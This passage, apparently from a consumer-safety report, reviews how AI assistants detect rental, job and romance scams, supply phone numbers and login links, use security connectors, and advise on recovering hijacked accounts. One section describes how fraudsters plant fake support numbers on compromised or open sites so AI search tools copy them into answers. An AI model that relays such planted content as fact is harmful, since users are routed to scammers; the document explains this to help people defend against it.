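Xu and colleagues built 20 such settings, each with one honest version and four fraudulent ones, and wrote every version in pushy, neutral and reassuringly professional wording. That made 300 conversations, 240 of them fraudulent. They fixed the text in advance so that every model received the same messages. After each of the contact's five messages, the model chose to continue, verify, warn or stop, and named the point of failure, if any. Any choice except "continue" counted as an intervention. In a separate test, each model received the whole conversation at once and gave a single answer.

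| Model | Frauds with an intervention, turn by turn | Share of those with the right reason at first | Honest conversations with an intervention, turn by turn | Frauds with an intervention, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | – | 0% | 0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 24.2% | 48.3% | 31.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 89.2% | 1.7% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 61.7% | 20.0% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 84.4% | 1.7% | 72.5% |

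(The last column comes from subtracting the published differences between the two tests.)

No model explicitly endorsed an unsafe step, but this is weak reassurance because the scoring did not count choosing "continue" as an endorsement. Qwen chose "continue" after every message of every fraud, so a renter who followed its advice would have paid.

The models that intervened usually first did so before the contact asked for documents and money. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o and Claude always did, and Llama did in 50 of 58 cases. The study's design helped them, because the decisive evidence always appeared before the request. In the Willow Hall case, the evidence came in the sixth message and the request in the eighth. Real fraudsters have no reason to reveal such evidence before making their request.

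Models often intervened for the wrong reason, especially when the contact was genuine but did not control the property. Claude intervened in 51 of these 60 conversations and identified the problem correctly in 16. GPT-4o intervened in 15 and was wrong about the reason every time. A warning that gives the wrong reason can fail, because a renter who is told to check whether Maya Chen really works for Northwood may phone the company, hear that she does, and pay.

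These cases may be a harsh test, though. In the Willow Hall version, a real employee from the wrong team asks the renter to pay through the company's real site, which looks more like an office mix-up than a theft. When the contact diverted the payment to an unauthorised site, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o and Claude intervened in 179 of 180 conversations. The two GPT models did much better here than they did overall, and missing a diverted payment is probably the failure that would cost a renter most.

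Some models also identified the problem correctly but did not act on it. When GPT-4.1-mini was shown whole conversations, it correctly identified 31 of the 60 impostors but chose "continue" for all 31. In an ordinary chat, the renter would at least read about the problem and might be more cautious than the model.

False alarms matter here because most landlords are presumably honest. If 10 of every 100 rental conversations were fraudulent, the rates in the table imply that GPT-4o would intervene in about 6 frauds and 18 honest conversations, and Claude in about 10 frauds and 1 or 2 honest conversations. An intervention may only be advice to verify something, which an honest landlord could resolve with a phone call. Tone also affected Llama, which intervened in 32.5% of the frauds with pushy wording and 17.5% of those with neutral wording, although the underlying facts were the same.

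All four models that ever intervened did so less often when they saw the whole conversation at once than when they saw it turn by turn. One reason is that a model that answers five times has five chances to object, though it can also raise a false alarm each time. GPT-4o intervened in a fifth of the honest conversations when it saw them turn by turn, but in none when it saw the whole text. Still, a renter who consults an assistant only once, just before paying, may get less protection than one who keeps it informed throughout.

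Even Claude's 96.3% doesn't show how well a renter at home would do, because the conversations were artificial and the contact never adapted to the assistant's advice. More importantly, the researchers supplied the official records that exposed each fraud. A real renter would have to find those records or have an assistant that could look them up.

### Job offers

The same researchers ran a smaller test on 100 invented job-search conversations, 80 of them fraudulent, and got very different results. Claude again intervened in about 96% of the frauds, but also in 17 of the 20 honest conversations. Llama intervened in every conversation, honest or not. Qwen, which had never objected to a rental, intervened in 90% of the job frauds and 16 of the honest offers. GPT-4.1-mini was the only model that raised no false alarms, but it caught only 56% of the frauds. A warning from any of the other models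 was therefore weak evidence that an offer was fraudulent.

Older models had the opposite problem with job scams. *Fraud-R1* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 2,141 scam messages that DeepSeek-R1 had written from the patterns in real cases. Each time a model asked for more details, the researchers sent a more elaborate version of the scam, adding credibility, then urgency, then an emotional appeal. A model failed if it fell for the scam or was still asking questions after four rounds.

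Each model took the test twice, once as an adviser and once playing the fraudster's target. As an adviser, GPT-4o recognised 76.7% of the fake job postings and 97.0% of the romance and other relationship scams. When it played the target, these figures fell to 1.3% and 71.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on job postings, with 97.7% as an adviser and 73.7% as the target. The adviser's role is closer to that of an assistant asked about an offer, while the target's role is closer to that of an AI agent applying for jobs on a person's behalf. Every message in the test was fraudulent, so the scores don't measure false alarms. These models are now well out of date.

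### What the victim tells the assistant

Researchers chose what the model saw in all these tests, but a real victim decides what to tell it and may leave out the part that matters. Someone who asks whether a trading site has good reviews may not mention that a man she has never met recommended it. She may also not want to know the answer. In *She knew he wasn't real. She was in love with him anyway*, Linderman (2026) describes Jean Booth, who exchanged messages for eight months with a man she had never met or spoken to by phone. On the day he was due to fly in, part of her knew he wouldn't come, but she badly wanted to believe he would.

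Margaret Loke, a widow in her seventies from San Jose, California, asked an AI assistant only after she had lost nearly $1 million. Sierra and Koury (2025) reported her case in *Pig butchering* for the television station ABC7. In May 2025 a friend put her in touch on Facebook with a man who called himself Ed. He wrote every morning, called her "honey", refused to meet and told her to keep the romance secret. Then he offered to teach her to invest in cryptocurrency.

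Loke began with $15,000, and the app showed a large profit within seconds. She then sent $120,000, $490,000 and $62,000 from her retirement account, followed by $300,000 borrowed against her home. The app now showed a balance of $2.4 million. When she tried to withdraw it, Ed said that the account was frozen and that she would lose everything unless she found another $1 million. She then consulted ChatGPT, which, as she remembers it, told her that this was a scam and that she should go to the police. She panicked, phoned Ed and accused him of scamming her.

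The case shows that a general-purpose assistant can recognise this kind of fraud from a victim's own account and give useful advice. It may have stopped her from borrowing more, as Ed was pressing her to ask her friends for money. But by then she had a frozen account and a demand for money to release it, which are very clear signs of fraud. We can't tell whether ChatGPT would have warned her in the first month, when she had only a charming correspondent and a secret to describe. The report doesn't give her question or the version of ChatGPT, and it relies on her memory of the answer. Successes are also more likely to reach the news, since a victim whom an assistant had wrongly reassured might never find out, or might not tell a reporter.

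A correct warning may also fail to persuade. Two months later, the same reporters covered Adan Look, a San Francisco retiree who lost more than $500,000 to a woman he had met on Facebook. His son and friends recognised the fraud and spent months trying to stop him (Sierra and Koury, 2026, *SF retiree loses $500K life savings to pig butcher scam*). Unlike Loke, who sought a second opinion once she was desperate, Look had packed his bags for a new life in Hawaii when his family were warning him.

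## Checking links, phone numbers and login pages

Some questions about a suspicious message have a factual answer, such as whether a phone number belongs to the user's bank or where to log in to a pension account. Reading the message more closely rarely helps, because a fraudster's support number looks just like a real one. The assistant can answer from what its model learned in training, search the web and summarise the results, or use a connector to query a security company's records.

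An assistant's reply may look much the same whether it came from memory, a web search or a connector to a database. Cited pages suggest a search and a named tool suggests a connector, while a reply with neither probably came from memory. These signs are useful because the methods fail in different ways. A model answering from memory can invent a detail, a search can turn up a page that a fraudster planted, and a database may have no entry for the link or number.

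### Answers from memory

A language model predicts a web address as it does any other text, rather than looking it up. A large bank's address appears so often in the training text that the model's prediction is nearly always correct. A small credit union's address may appear only a few times, and the model may then invent a plausible one, such as the institution's name followed by "online" and ".com". Phone numbers are even harder to predict because most of the digits follow no pattern, and a reader can't tell by looking that a number is wrong. Even a number that the model recalls correctly may have changed since the model was trained.

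Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a 2025 test. Netcraft, which sells phishing detection and fake-site removal, asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands in industries such as finance, retail and technology. The prompts were ordinary requests, such as one from a user who had lost a bookmark and wanted the brand's login site. Another asked for the official site and added, "I want to make sure I'm on the right site." Netcraft mentions no web search, so the answers presumably came from the models' training data.

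Over several rounds, the models gave 131 different hostnames (full site names, such as login.example.com) on 97 domains. Of these domains, 64 belonged to the right brand and 5 to unrelated, legitimate businesses. The other 28 were unregistered, parked (registered but unused) or had no active content. Netcraft's headline finding is that 34% of the 131 hostnames did not belong to the brand, but in its breakdown 34% is the share of domains (33 of 97).

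Netcraft counted each domain once, however often the models offered it, and found that the brands didn't own 34% of them. This doesn't support its conclusion that more than one in three users could end up on a site that the brand doesn't own. If someone asks about a bank 20 times and gets the right address 18 times and two different wrong ones once each, two of the three domains are wrong but only a tenth of the answers are. The share of wrong answers in Netcraft's test could have been well below 34%, or above it if the models kept repeating the same wrong domains.

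None of the wrong domains in the breakdown was an active phishing site, so a user who followed one would usually have reached a dead page. But a fraudster could ask the same model the same questions and register the invented domains that nobody owns. Netcraft found that the model gave wrong addresses more often for regional banks and credit unions than for global companies, perhaps because the regional institutions' addresses are rarer in the training text. GPT-4.1 is now several generations old, so we can infer little from the 34% figure about how often current assistants get a login page wrong.

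### How often current models guess

A model that doesn't know a phone number can still give a useful answer by admitting it. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often they do this with a test called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain that the models get no search or other tools, and that the instructions tell them to answer only if confident. A grading model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is

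guessing rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate excludes correct answers. A rate of 50% means that, of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to half and declined or only partly answered the rest. It doesn't mean that half of all the model's answers were wrong.

The latest figures differ widely between companies. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, put it at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

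For someone who has just received an answer, the more useful figure is the chance that it is wrong, which also depends on how many questions the model can answer correctly. The October figures allow an estimate for some models. Gemini 4 Argon answered about 48% of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 4% of the remaining 52%, or about 2% of all questions, so roughly one in 25 of its answers was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With its guessing rate of 50%, that implies about 65% correct and 17% wrong, so about one in five of its answers was wrong. Both estimates leave out partly correct answers. Claude answered more questions correctly, but a person who acted on every answer would have gone wrong more often with Claude than with Argon.

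Argon's caution is better when users ask for contact details, because an invented phone number could connect them to anyone. If an assistant declines to give a bank's number, the user can find it on a bank card in about a minute.

A newer model is not necessarily more cautious. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51% on an earlier version of the test, down from its predecessor's 92%. On the current version, GPT-6 Astra guessed 50% of the time and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 59%. The current version has 3,000 questions, and its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

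These rates are only a rough guide to how assistants handle phone numbers and login pages. Like requests for a phone number, the test questions have short, exact answers, but they cover specialist knowledge in fields such as law, health and engineering. Any current model can probably give a major bank's web address, but a small credit union's support number is more like the test questions, so the tendency to guess matters there. People at home also rarely tell an assistant to answer only if it is sure, so it may guess more often for them than in the test. But many assistants can search the web, which the test forbids.

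### Planted pages in web searches

An assistant that searches the web doesn't have to recall a link or phone number from memory, but its answer is then only as good as the pages it finds. Fraudsters were planting false support numbers in search results long before chatbots. NPR (2017) found that a number at the top of Google's results for "Facebook customer service" led to a scam.

The same trick now works on AI systems that search. Gizmodo describes a report by Aurascape, an AI security company, on how fraudsters get their phone numbers into answers from the AI search engine Perplexity and Google's AI-written search summaries, called AI Overviews. Some break into government, university or WordPress sites and upload pages or PDFs. Others use sites where anyone can post, such as YouTube and Yelp. They match the wording to what a customer would type, format the text as a simple list or as questions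 and answers, and repeat the brand's name and the false number several times. The assistant finds a page on a respectable site that seems to answer the question and copies the number into its reply. Fraudsters can do this without tampering with the model or hiding instructions for it in the page.

In Aurascape's tests, Perplexity gave out a scam phone number for Emirates airline reservations. A Gizmodo reporter then tried to reproduce the problem and couldn't. Perplexity responded that several conflicting Emirates numbers were circulating online, refused to pick one even when pressed, and recommended finding the number on the airline's own website. The assistant may have become more careful in general, or the company may have fixed only the examples that Aurascape published, and one reporter's quick test can't show which.

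Two customers report that Google's AI Overviews gave them scammers' phone numbers. According to Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray*, Alex Rivlin searched for the customer service number of the cruise line Royal Caribbean to book a shuttle. The people who answered knew the company's prices and terminology, and he gave them his credit card details before he realised they were frauds. In India, a customer with a missing order from Swiggy Instamart, a grocery delivery service, rang a number from AI Overviews. The supposed agent asked the customer to share their phone screen and accept a payment request. Swiggy Instamart had no phone support, only chat.

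Google said it was aware of the problem, was working to improve its results and had taken action against some of the numbers. Removing known numbers helps only until fraudsters plant new ones, which is easy to do. These accounts don't show how common the problem is, because people who reach the real company have no reason to post about it.

Login pages are open to the same attack. Netcraft asked Perplexity for the address of the Wells Fargo login page, explaining that a bookmark had stopped working. The top link led to a fake Wells Fargo site built with Google's free website service, and the real site appeared further down. Ordinary search results can contain the same error, as NPR found, but they show several addresses that a user can compare. Users can't make that comparison when an assistant replies with a single number or link.

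### A help line that didn't exist

The best-documented loss is that of Dave Gaudreau, a former member of Manitoba's provincial parliament, who wanted help moving his Facebook app to a new phone in 2024. According to heise's *Meta AI directs Facebook users to fraudsters*, he searched online for a support number and suspected that the one he found might be a scam. He then opened Facebook Messenger and asked Meta's own chatbot, Meta AI, whether the number was genuine.

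Meta AI replied that the number "is indeed a legitimate Facebook support number" (quoted in Willison, 2024, *Man caught in scam*) and added that Meta listed it as a support contact. But Facebook offered its users no phone support. Gaudreau called the number, and the man who answered persuaded him to install another app on his phone. The thieves then used his PayPal account to buy a $500 Apple gift card and tried to buy Bitcoin with his credit card, but his bank blocked the Bitcoin purchase. He ended the call after his wife became suspicious. PayPal later refunded the $500. Meta told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that it could not verify the false information, and that Meta AI "can sometimes provide incorrect information".

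A company's name on a chatbot doesn't mean that its answers come from the company's records. Willison, a software developer, argues that users will inevitably misunderstand this, however many disclaimers a company adds. Gaudreau understandably assumed that Meta's chatbot would know Meta's phone numbers, but Meta AI was a general chatbot running on the Llama 3 language model. Meta's account-support assistant came later.

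Gaudreau's question may have made things worse because it included the number, so the model only had to confirm it. The correct answer, that Facebook had no such line, was harder to produce. A model has probably seen many pages giving a phone number for a well-known company and very few stating that the company doesn't have one. Swiggy's customer ran into the same problem.

Gaudreau said afterwards that he no longer trusted AI. University of Manitoba's *Winnipeg man caught in scam* (2024) records that David Gerhard, the head of computer science at Gaudreau's local university, agreed with him and called AI "a very powerful tool that makes mistakes". The case involves a model from 2024. A current assistant might well search first and find that Facebook has no help line, but it might also find the fraudster's page.

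### What the connectors check

A connector lets the model check a link or phone number with a security company instead of relying on its memory. The user adds the connector in the assistant's settings and then asks about a message. The model sends the link or number to the company's system and uses the result to write its reply. Three well-known makers of consumer security software now offer this in both ChatGPT and Claude. Malwarebytes (2026) announced its ChatGPT version in February, and McAfee followed in May. Norton, which had launched in ChatGPT earlier in the year, added a Claude version in July (Salivio, 2026, *Norton adds scam checks to Claude across all tiers*).

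| Connector | What the user can send | What it checks | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malwarebytes | Links, phone numbers, emails, domains, screenshots | The company's threat records and domain ownership details | A scam verdict, a risk level and details of who owns the domain |
| Norton | Whole messages, images, links | Whether a link is known to be malicious, and the language and context of the message | A judgement of safe, risky or scam, with advice |
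| McAfee | Links, texts, emails, social media posts, screenshots | The link's reputation, and signs in the message such as urgency and tone | An explanation of the risk, with next steps |

People can use the ChatGPT version of Malwarebytes without subscribing to the security product, and Help Net Security's *Product showcase* reports the same for McAfee's version. Users of either version send their material to a second company, so it makes sense to remove account numbers and other private details first. Anthropic's *Malwarebytes*, the connector's page in Claude's directory, warns that Anthropic cannot verify that connectors will work as intended or stay unchanged.

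A match in a threat database is strong evidence of fraud, because somebody has already seen that link or number used for it. A missing entry is much weaker evidence of safety, because fraudsters can register a domain in the morning and send out texts that afternoon, before anyone has reported it.

A link can be malicious even when a database lookup finds no threats, and the chance is calculated as for any other "safe" verdict. Suppose, for illustration, that half the links people ask about are malicious, and the database lists 60% of those and no harmless ones. An unlisted link then has a 29% chance of being malicious. If the database lists 90% of the malicious links, the chance is still 9%. An assistant that reports "no threats found" as "safe" therefore introduces an error that was not in the lookup.

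Domain ownership details can reveal some scams that a threat database misses. If a message supposedly from a courier links to a domain registered last week, that domain almost certainly isn't the courier's main site. But this check fails when a fraudster builds a page on somebody else's domain. The fake Wells Fargo page was on a Google address, so a lookup of the domain's owner would have returned Google. A clean record for a phone number also proves little, because callers can display a false number. A friendly "wrong number" text contains no link to look up, and its sender's number may be too new to have a record.

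Norton and McAfee also judge the wording of the message, which helps when there is no database entry, but this judgment has the same weaknesses as any other verdict based on text. Norton acknowledges in the App Store listing for Genie, the scam detector behind its connector, that the tool may not be able to tell whether a message is a scam, depending on the content.

Most descriptions of these connectors come from the companies that make them. In Tom's Guide's *I thought this credit card alert was real*, a journalist tried Norton in ChatGPT. The first message contained too little information for a useful answer, but every later verdict was accurate. These results are encouraging, but an informal trial can't show how often the tool misses scams. A proper test would use links only a few hours old, along with clumsy but genuine company messages, and would run the same assistant with and without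 the connector.

### Why an independent channel settles the question

An AI assistant's verdict on a text message is an estimate of how closely the message resembles known frauds. If someone gets a text about a £1.99 fee to release a parcel, the courier's own app can show from the courier's records whether the fee is real. If the app shows no fee, the recipient can ignore the link, however convincing the message is. If it does show one, they can pay it in the app, whether or not the text was genuine.

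This works because a fraudster would struggle to change the number printed on a bank card that someone has carried for two years, or an app they installed long before the message arrived. The fraudster writes the message, chooses the link and answers the phone number, and may also have planted the page that the assistant finds. Gaudreau did seek a second opinion, but a chatbot adds no new evidence when it repeats a number from the question or from the web page where he found it. A check is useful only if it would probably have given a different answer had the number been false.

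The assistant can still help by telling the person where to look. For example, it can safely suggest ringing the number on the back of a bank card, because it doesn't have to supply a number that might be made up. Perplexity's eventual answer about Emirates was nearly as good, though it relied on the model getting the airline's web address right. Somebody who gets an address this way can check it against an old statement or booking confirmation before typing in a password.

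The person also has to ask the right question. In the invented Willow Hall rental, that meant asking the company who was handling Unit 4B and where to pay, not just whether Maya Chen worked there. In a romance scam, there may be no organisation to ring. Someone dealing with a landlord or employer for the first time has no bank card or old statement to check for contact details, so they need another trustworthy source, such as an official register of companies.

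A familiar channel also can't provide an independent check once an intruder controls it. If an odd request for money comes from a colleague's email account, the thief may be the one who answers a reply and offers reassurance, so it is safer to phone the colleague on a number saved earlier.

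## Recovering a hijacked account

An assistant can list recovery steps for the man in the opening example, whose email password and recovery phone number somebody changed overnight, but it can't prove to his email provider that he owns the account.

### The order of the steps

Each step protects the next. If malware on his laptop records what he types, a new password goes straight to the thief. If he secures his bank account while the thief still reads his email, the thief can request another password reset.

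| Step | What an assistant can do | What only the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use a clean device | Ask what happened and help choose a device | Show which devices have signed in recently |
| 2. Regain access | Explain the recovery form and help draft an appeal | Check identity and restore the account |
| 3. End other sessions | Explain unfamiliar entries in the list of devices | List the open sessions and close them |
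| 4. Remove other ways in | Explain what a forwarding rule or app permission does | Show the current settings and delete them |
| 5. Secure linked accounts | Help list and rank them | Reset each account (the bank, shop or other company that runs it) |

A clean device is one that the intruder probably hasn't compromised. If the man typed his password into a fake login page, his laptop may be clean. If he recently installed a program from an unfamiliar site, malware may have stolen the password, and he should use his phone instead. An assistant can ask what happened, but in an ordinary chat it can't inspect the laptop. A brand-new device can make recovery harder, because some providers treat a familiar device and location as evidence of ownership. A phone that he has used with the account for months and has no reason to suspect is therefore a good choice.

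To regain access, the account owner should open the provider's app or type its web address by hand, because a notice about changed account details may be fake and an assistant may invent a support number. The owner should act quickly, since some providers accept the old recovery phone number for a few days after someone replaces it. The recovery form may ask for earlier passwords or the date the account was opened. An assistant can suggest where to look for these, but the owner should enter them only in the form, not in the chat.

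People ask AI models for help recovering accounts. One of the real requests examined in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) was for a detailed appeal asking Google to unblock an account. Drafting the appeal is usually the easy part. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on security questions adapted from Reddit posts. One question came from someone whose account on the shopping site Taobao was frozen and who had just spent half an hour creating four new ones. Most answers didn't mention that opening several accounts looks suspicious and can delay recovery. A model gave another person who had lost an account the name and email address of a company vice-president to write to.

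The thief may still be signed in after the owner regains access and sets a new password. A session is a signed-in connection that stays open without requiring the password again. Not all services close other sessions when the password changes, so the owner should check the list of sessions and sign out any they don't recognise. An unfamiliar session may only be the owner's old tablet. Meiklejohn and colleagues criticised an answer that called a login "incredibly alarming" without considering that a family might share the account.

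A new password also leaves other ways into the account open. The thief's phone number may still be the recovery number. A forwarding rule may copy every incoming message to the thief, and a filter may hide warnings from the bank. A connected app, which the owner or an intruder has allowed to read the mailbox, may keep its access. The man can paste a rule he doesn't understand into an assistant and ask what it does, but the assistant can't assess a rule he hasn't found. He should remove the thief's number before turning on two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof such as a code from a phone. Otherwise the codes may go to the thief.

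He can then change the passwords on any accounts that send resets to this mailbox or shared its old password. If he can't get back into his email within minutes, he should ring the number on his bank card straight away, before recovering the mailbox, because the thief may already be using it to reach his money.

Models have sometimes given security steps in an order that nobody could follow. *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained* (Prakash, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes several cases. GPT-4 advised people who had lost a security key to revoke it, which they couldn't do until they had recovered the account. It also told people with an infected computer to disconnect from the internet and then download antivirus software. When the researchers asked what to do if somebody had discovered the master password of a password manager, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 all left out two essential steps, revoking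 the intruder's access and changing every password stored in it.

### How experts graded the answers

Prakash and colleagues found these mistakes in an expert evaluation of GPT-4's security advice. They asked the model 900 questions, mostly taken from the help pages of government agencies, universities, banks, security companies and well-known products, and it answered without web search. Five researchers spent six months comparing the answers with official documents and other authoritative sources.

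| Questions | Fully accurate | Fully thorough |
|---|---|---|
| All 900 | 73% | 68% |
| How-to questions (299) | 69% | 57% |
| Passwords, sign-in and account recovery (449) | 69% | 69% |
| Antivirus and malware (163) | 61% | 59% |

Only about 1% of the answers were mostly wrong. The other inaccurate answers mixed correct and incorrect information, which is a bigger problem in instructions than in a definition. Somebody who reads a slightly wrong definition of malware still has a fair idea of what it is, but somebody who follows instructions with one wrong step may get stuck there. A missing step can be worse because the person doesn't notice it. The man with the hijacked mailbox could finish an incomplete list and believe he was safe while the forwarding rule was still active.

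Account recovery nearly always involves a particular company, and GPT-4 also did worse on questions about a particular company, product or platform. It gave an accurate, thorough and relevant answer to 44% of those questions, compared with 60% of the others.

The most common content error was wrong or incomplete menu steps, which the researchers counted 169 times across the three models. For example, one Gemini answer included a step to open "Preferences" in Apple's Safari browser, which no longer has a menu item of that name. The researchers suggest that these errors occur because companies keep rearranging their menus and because models mix up products with similar settings. The count doesn't measure how often each model makes this error, because the team graded Gemini and Llama 3 only on questions that GPT-4 had answered imperfectly. A style problem was even more common. In 260 cases,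 answers opened with flattery or with information the user plainly already had, which wastes a hurried user's time but doesn't send them to the wrong page.

The researchers advise people not to rely on these models for how-to questions at all. That seems too strict for an account takeover, where much of an assistant's value is in helping people know which settings to look for. A suggestion to check whether mail is being forwarded is useful even if the assistant names the wrong menu, as long as the person then finds the setting through the provider's own help page. This reasoning doesn't extend to contact details, because GPT-4 gave email addresses in six of its answers and none of them was valid.

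### Newer tests

In March 2023, Chen, Arunasalam and Celik found in *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?* that ChatGPT and Google's Bard endorsed, on average, about a fifth of common misconceptions about security and privacy. GPT-4 is long out of date, but two tests from June 2026 give a more recent picture.

Kim and colleagues took 270 requests for security or privacy advice from a public collection of real chats and gave each one to five models ten times. The three commercial models could search the web. GPT-5.5 had an average score of at least 7 out of 10, which the researchers count as good, on 98% of the requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that score on 94% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91%, but Llama 4, which anyone can download, reached it on only 47%.

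These figures can't be compared with the 73% for GPT-4 to measure how much models have improved, because an answer could score 7 despite faults that would have stopped it from counting as fully accurate. The graders were also AI models, the same three commercial ones that did best. GPT-5.5 and Gemini each gave their own answers the highest marks, so the researchers averaged the three sets of scores and checked a sample themselves. They also found that a model's answers could be inconsistent. They asked Claude twice whether the padlock and "https" in a web address mean that a site is safe. Both answers were correct that they don't, but the two disagreed about what the padlock and "https" do guarantee.

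Meiklejohn and colleagues were less reassured. They wrote a separate marking scheme for each of 450 questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used the schemes to grade 40,500 answers. The average score was 82% overall, 80% for questions about access to accounts, 83% for hacked accounts and devices, and 88% for scams. OpenAI's GPT-5.0 did best overall, with 85% on account access and 90% on hacked accounts and devices, even though the grader was a Google model and most of the researchers work for Google.

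A score of 82% is less impressive than it sounds because answers earned points for avoiding mistakes as well as for including useful facts. In a worked example, someone described a complicated method of destroying sensitive files and asked if it was necessary. The answer called the method thorough and missed that copies of the files could survive outside the encrypted folder. It still scored 56%, while a blank reply would have scored 42% because it contained no mistakes.

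The low scores are therefore more informative than the average. Across all models, 14% of answers scored below 65%. The share was 7% for GPT-5.0 and 36% for Qwen 3. Newer versions were not reliably better, and most changes within a model family were small. One answer advised a person who suspected malware to get rid of the device, an expensive first step when cheaper ones might have worked.

Neither test shows whether assistants have stopped inventing menu steps. Meiklejohn and colleagues left out questions whose answers depended on the version of an app or operating system, because those answers would soon change. Kim and colleagues let the commercial models search the web, which ought to help with menus, but they didn't measure menu steps separately. A person who needs exact steps can ask the assistant to find the provider's current help page, then open the page and follow it.

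### When changing the password is dangerous

These steps can go badly wrong when the intruder is a spouse or partner rather than the distant stranger assumed so far.

If a woman realises that her husband has been reading her email, the standard advice to change her password is technically correct, but following it may fail or put her in danger. If he has put spyware on her phone, he may see the new password as she types it. If they share the account, or its recovery number is his, he can change the password back. If the change does lock him out, he will know she has found out, and he may become violent, delete messages she needs as evidence, or start watching her in a way she doesn't notice. Before she changes anything, it may be safer for her to switch to a device he has never handled, save the evidence, and plan what to do if he reacts.

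*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise this danger. Technology-facilitated abuse means using phones, accounts, trackers and other devices to watch, harass or control somebody. The researchers collected 193 questions from earlier research, Reddit and Quora, and tested two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two chatbots designed for people abused by a partner, Ruth (which runs on a Claude model) and Aimee (which runs on a GPT model).

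Of the 193 questions, 54 looked like they might come from abusers. Experts graded 268 answers to the other 139 questions: all of GPT-4o's and 43 from each of the other three. They judged each answer for accuracy, completeness and safety, and rated 86% imperfect on at least one. They rated 54% of GPT-4o's answers unsafe, the lowest share of the four, and 74% of Aimee's, the highest.

An answer was often "unsafe" because it lacked a warning that the experts considered essential, even if it recommended nothing reckless. In 88 cases, the answer didn't warn the person against alerting the abuser before collecting evidence. In 80, it didn't mention that changing settings could make the abuse worse. Models also recommended new passwords in 11 cases involving shared accounts, where the other person could often get back in, and in 16 cases of online harassment. In one of the harassment cases, a former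 partner had posted an intimate video, which a new password would not remove.

Some omissions involved steps that the man with the hijacked mailbox also has to take. In 19 cases, the models did not recommend securing accounts from a safe device, such as a library computer or a phone borrowed from a specialist clinic. In 15, they overlooked security questions, which a partner can often answer because they probably know details such as the name of the person's first school.

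The standard was strict because a single reply had to satisfy the experts on all three counts. In a real conversation, the assistant could ask who else uses the phone. The study also had no human comparison, so we don't know how often a helpline volunteer answering the same question in one message would have left out a warning. But the researchers made the task easier by telling GPT-4o and Claude that the user was a victim of abuse and that safety came first. A person at home might ask only how to keep somebody out of an email account.

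The researchers also asked 114 survivors of this kind of abuse how confident they would be in following the advice and how difficult it would be. Their ratings didn't differ significantly between answers the experts considered perfect and imperfect ones, but the comparison included only 22 perfect answers, so it could have missed a modest difference. It is still worrying that survivors were most confident about following advice from Aimee, whose answers the experts most often judged unsafe.

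The survivors did recognise the danger in their own comments, raising the fear of provoking the abuser 72 times. One said it would be hard to get a separate phone plan while a spouse was paying the bills, and that it could start an argument about why they wanted one. They also complained 71 times that answers were overwhelming, and more than half of those complaints concerned Ruth, which had answered one question with 692 words. If a chatbot adds every possible warning, readers may therefore stop before they reach the most important one.

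All four models in the abuse study are now old, and the researchers didn't test any that reason at length before answering. But the problem persisted in June 2026. Meiklejohn and colleagues found that most models explained how to remove spyware without mentioning that its sudden disappearance could provoke violence. When asked how to hide a location from an abuser, one model suggested visiting a shop in disguise, on the grounds that "abusers rarely go to stores midday."

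*When AI gives advice, correct is not enough*, from the same NYU research team, proposes judging advice by what happens if the user follows it. That is a better test than accuracy for account recovery in general. "Change your password" passes if the intruder is a stranger and the device is clean, but may fail otherwise. An assistant can check both conditions by asking who else might have access to the device and the account before it gives any steps.

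### Whether people follow the advice

Good instructions help only if people follow them. In *Can a Cybersecurity Question Answering Assistant Help Change User Behavior?*, Duesterwald, Yang and Sadeh gave 51 people a browser add-on that answered security questions using GPT-4. Participants had to ask at least two questions a day for ten days. Each evening they rated the answers and reported whether they had followed the advice.

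Some participants received GPT-4's ordinary answers. For the others, the add-on attached an instruction for the model to remember that the user was not a technical expert and to explain the risks of ignoring its advice. People reported following the advice in 40% of the ordinary answers and 51% of those written with the extra instruction. The figures rise to 67% and 81% when they include advice that people definitely or probably planned to follow.

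The difference may be smaller than it looks. The researchers assigned people evenly to the two groups, but 32 finished in the ordinary group and only 19 in the other, so people who disliked the more alarming answers may have dropped out more often. The statistical tests also appear to treat the 1,045 rated answers as independent, although each person contributed about 20. At the end of the study, those who had received the extra instruction rated the tool slightly less helpful overall, at 3.79 out of 5 compared with 4.09.

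The behaviour figures are all self-reported, and some people admitted asking questions only to meet the daily quota. Somebody who has just lost an email account has a stronger reason to act, so the share who follow recovery advice may well be higher, which would also make mistakes in that advice more serious. An answer that stresses the risk of leaving a password unchanged may lead a careless person to act sensibly, but it may also lead the woman in the earlier example to act before she is safe.

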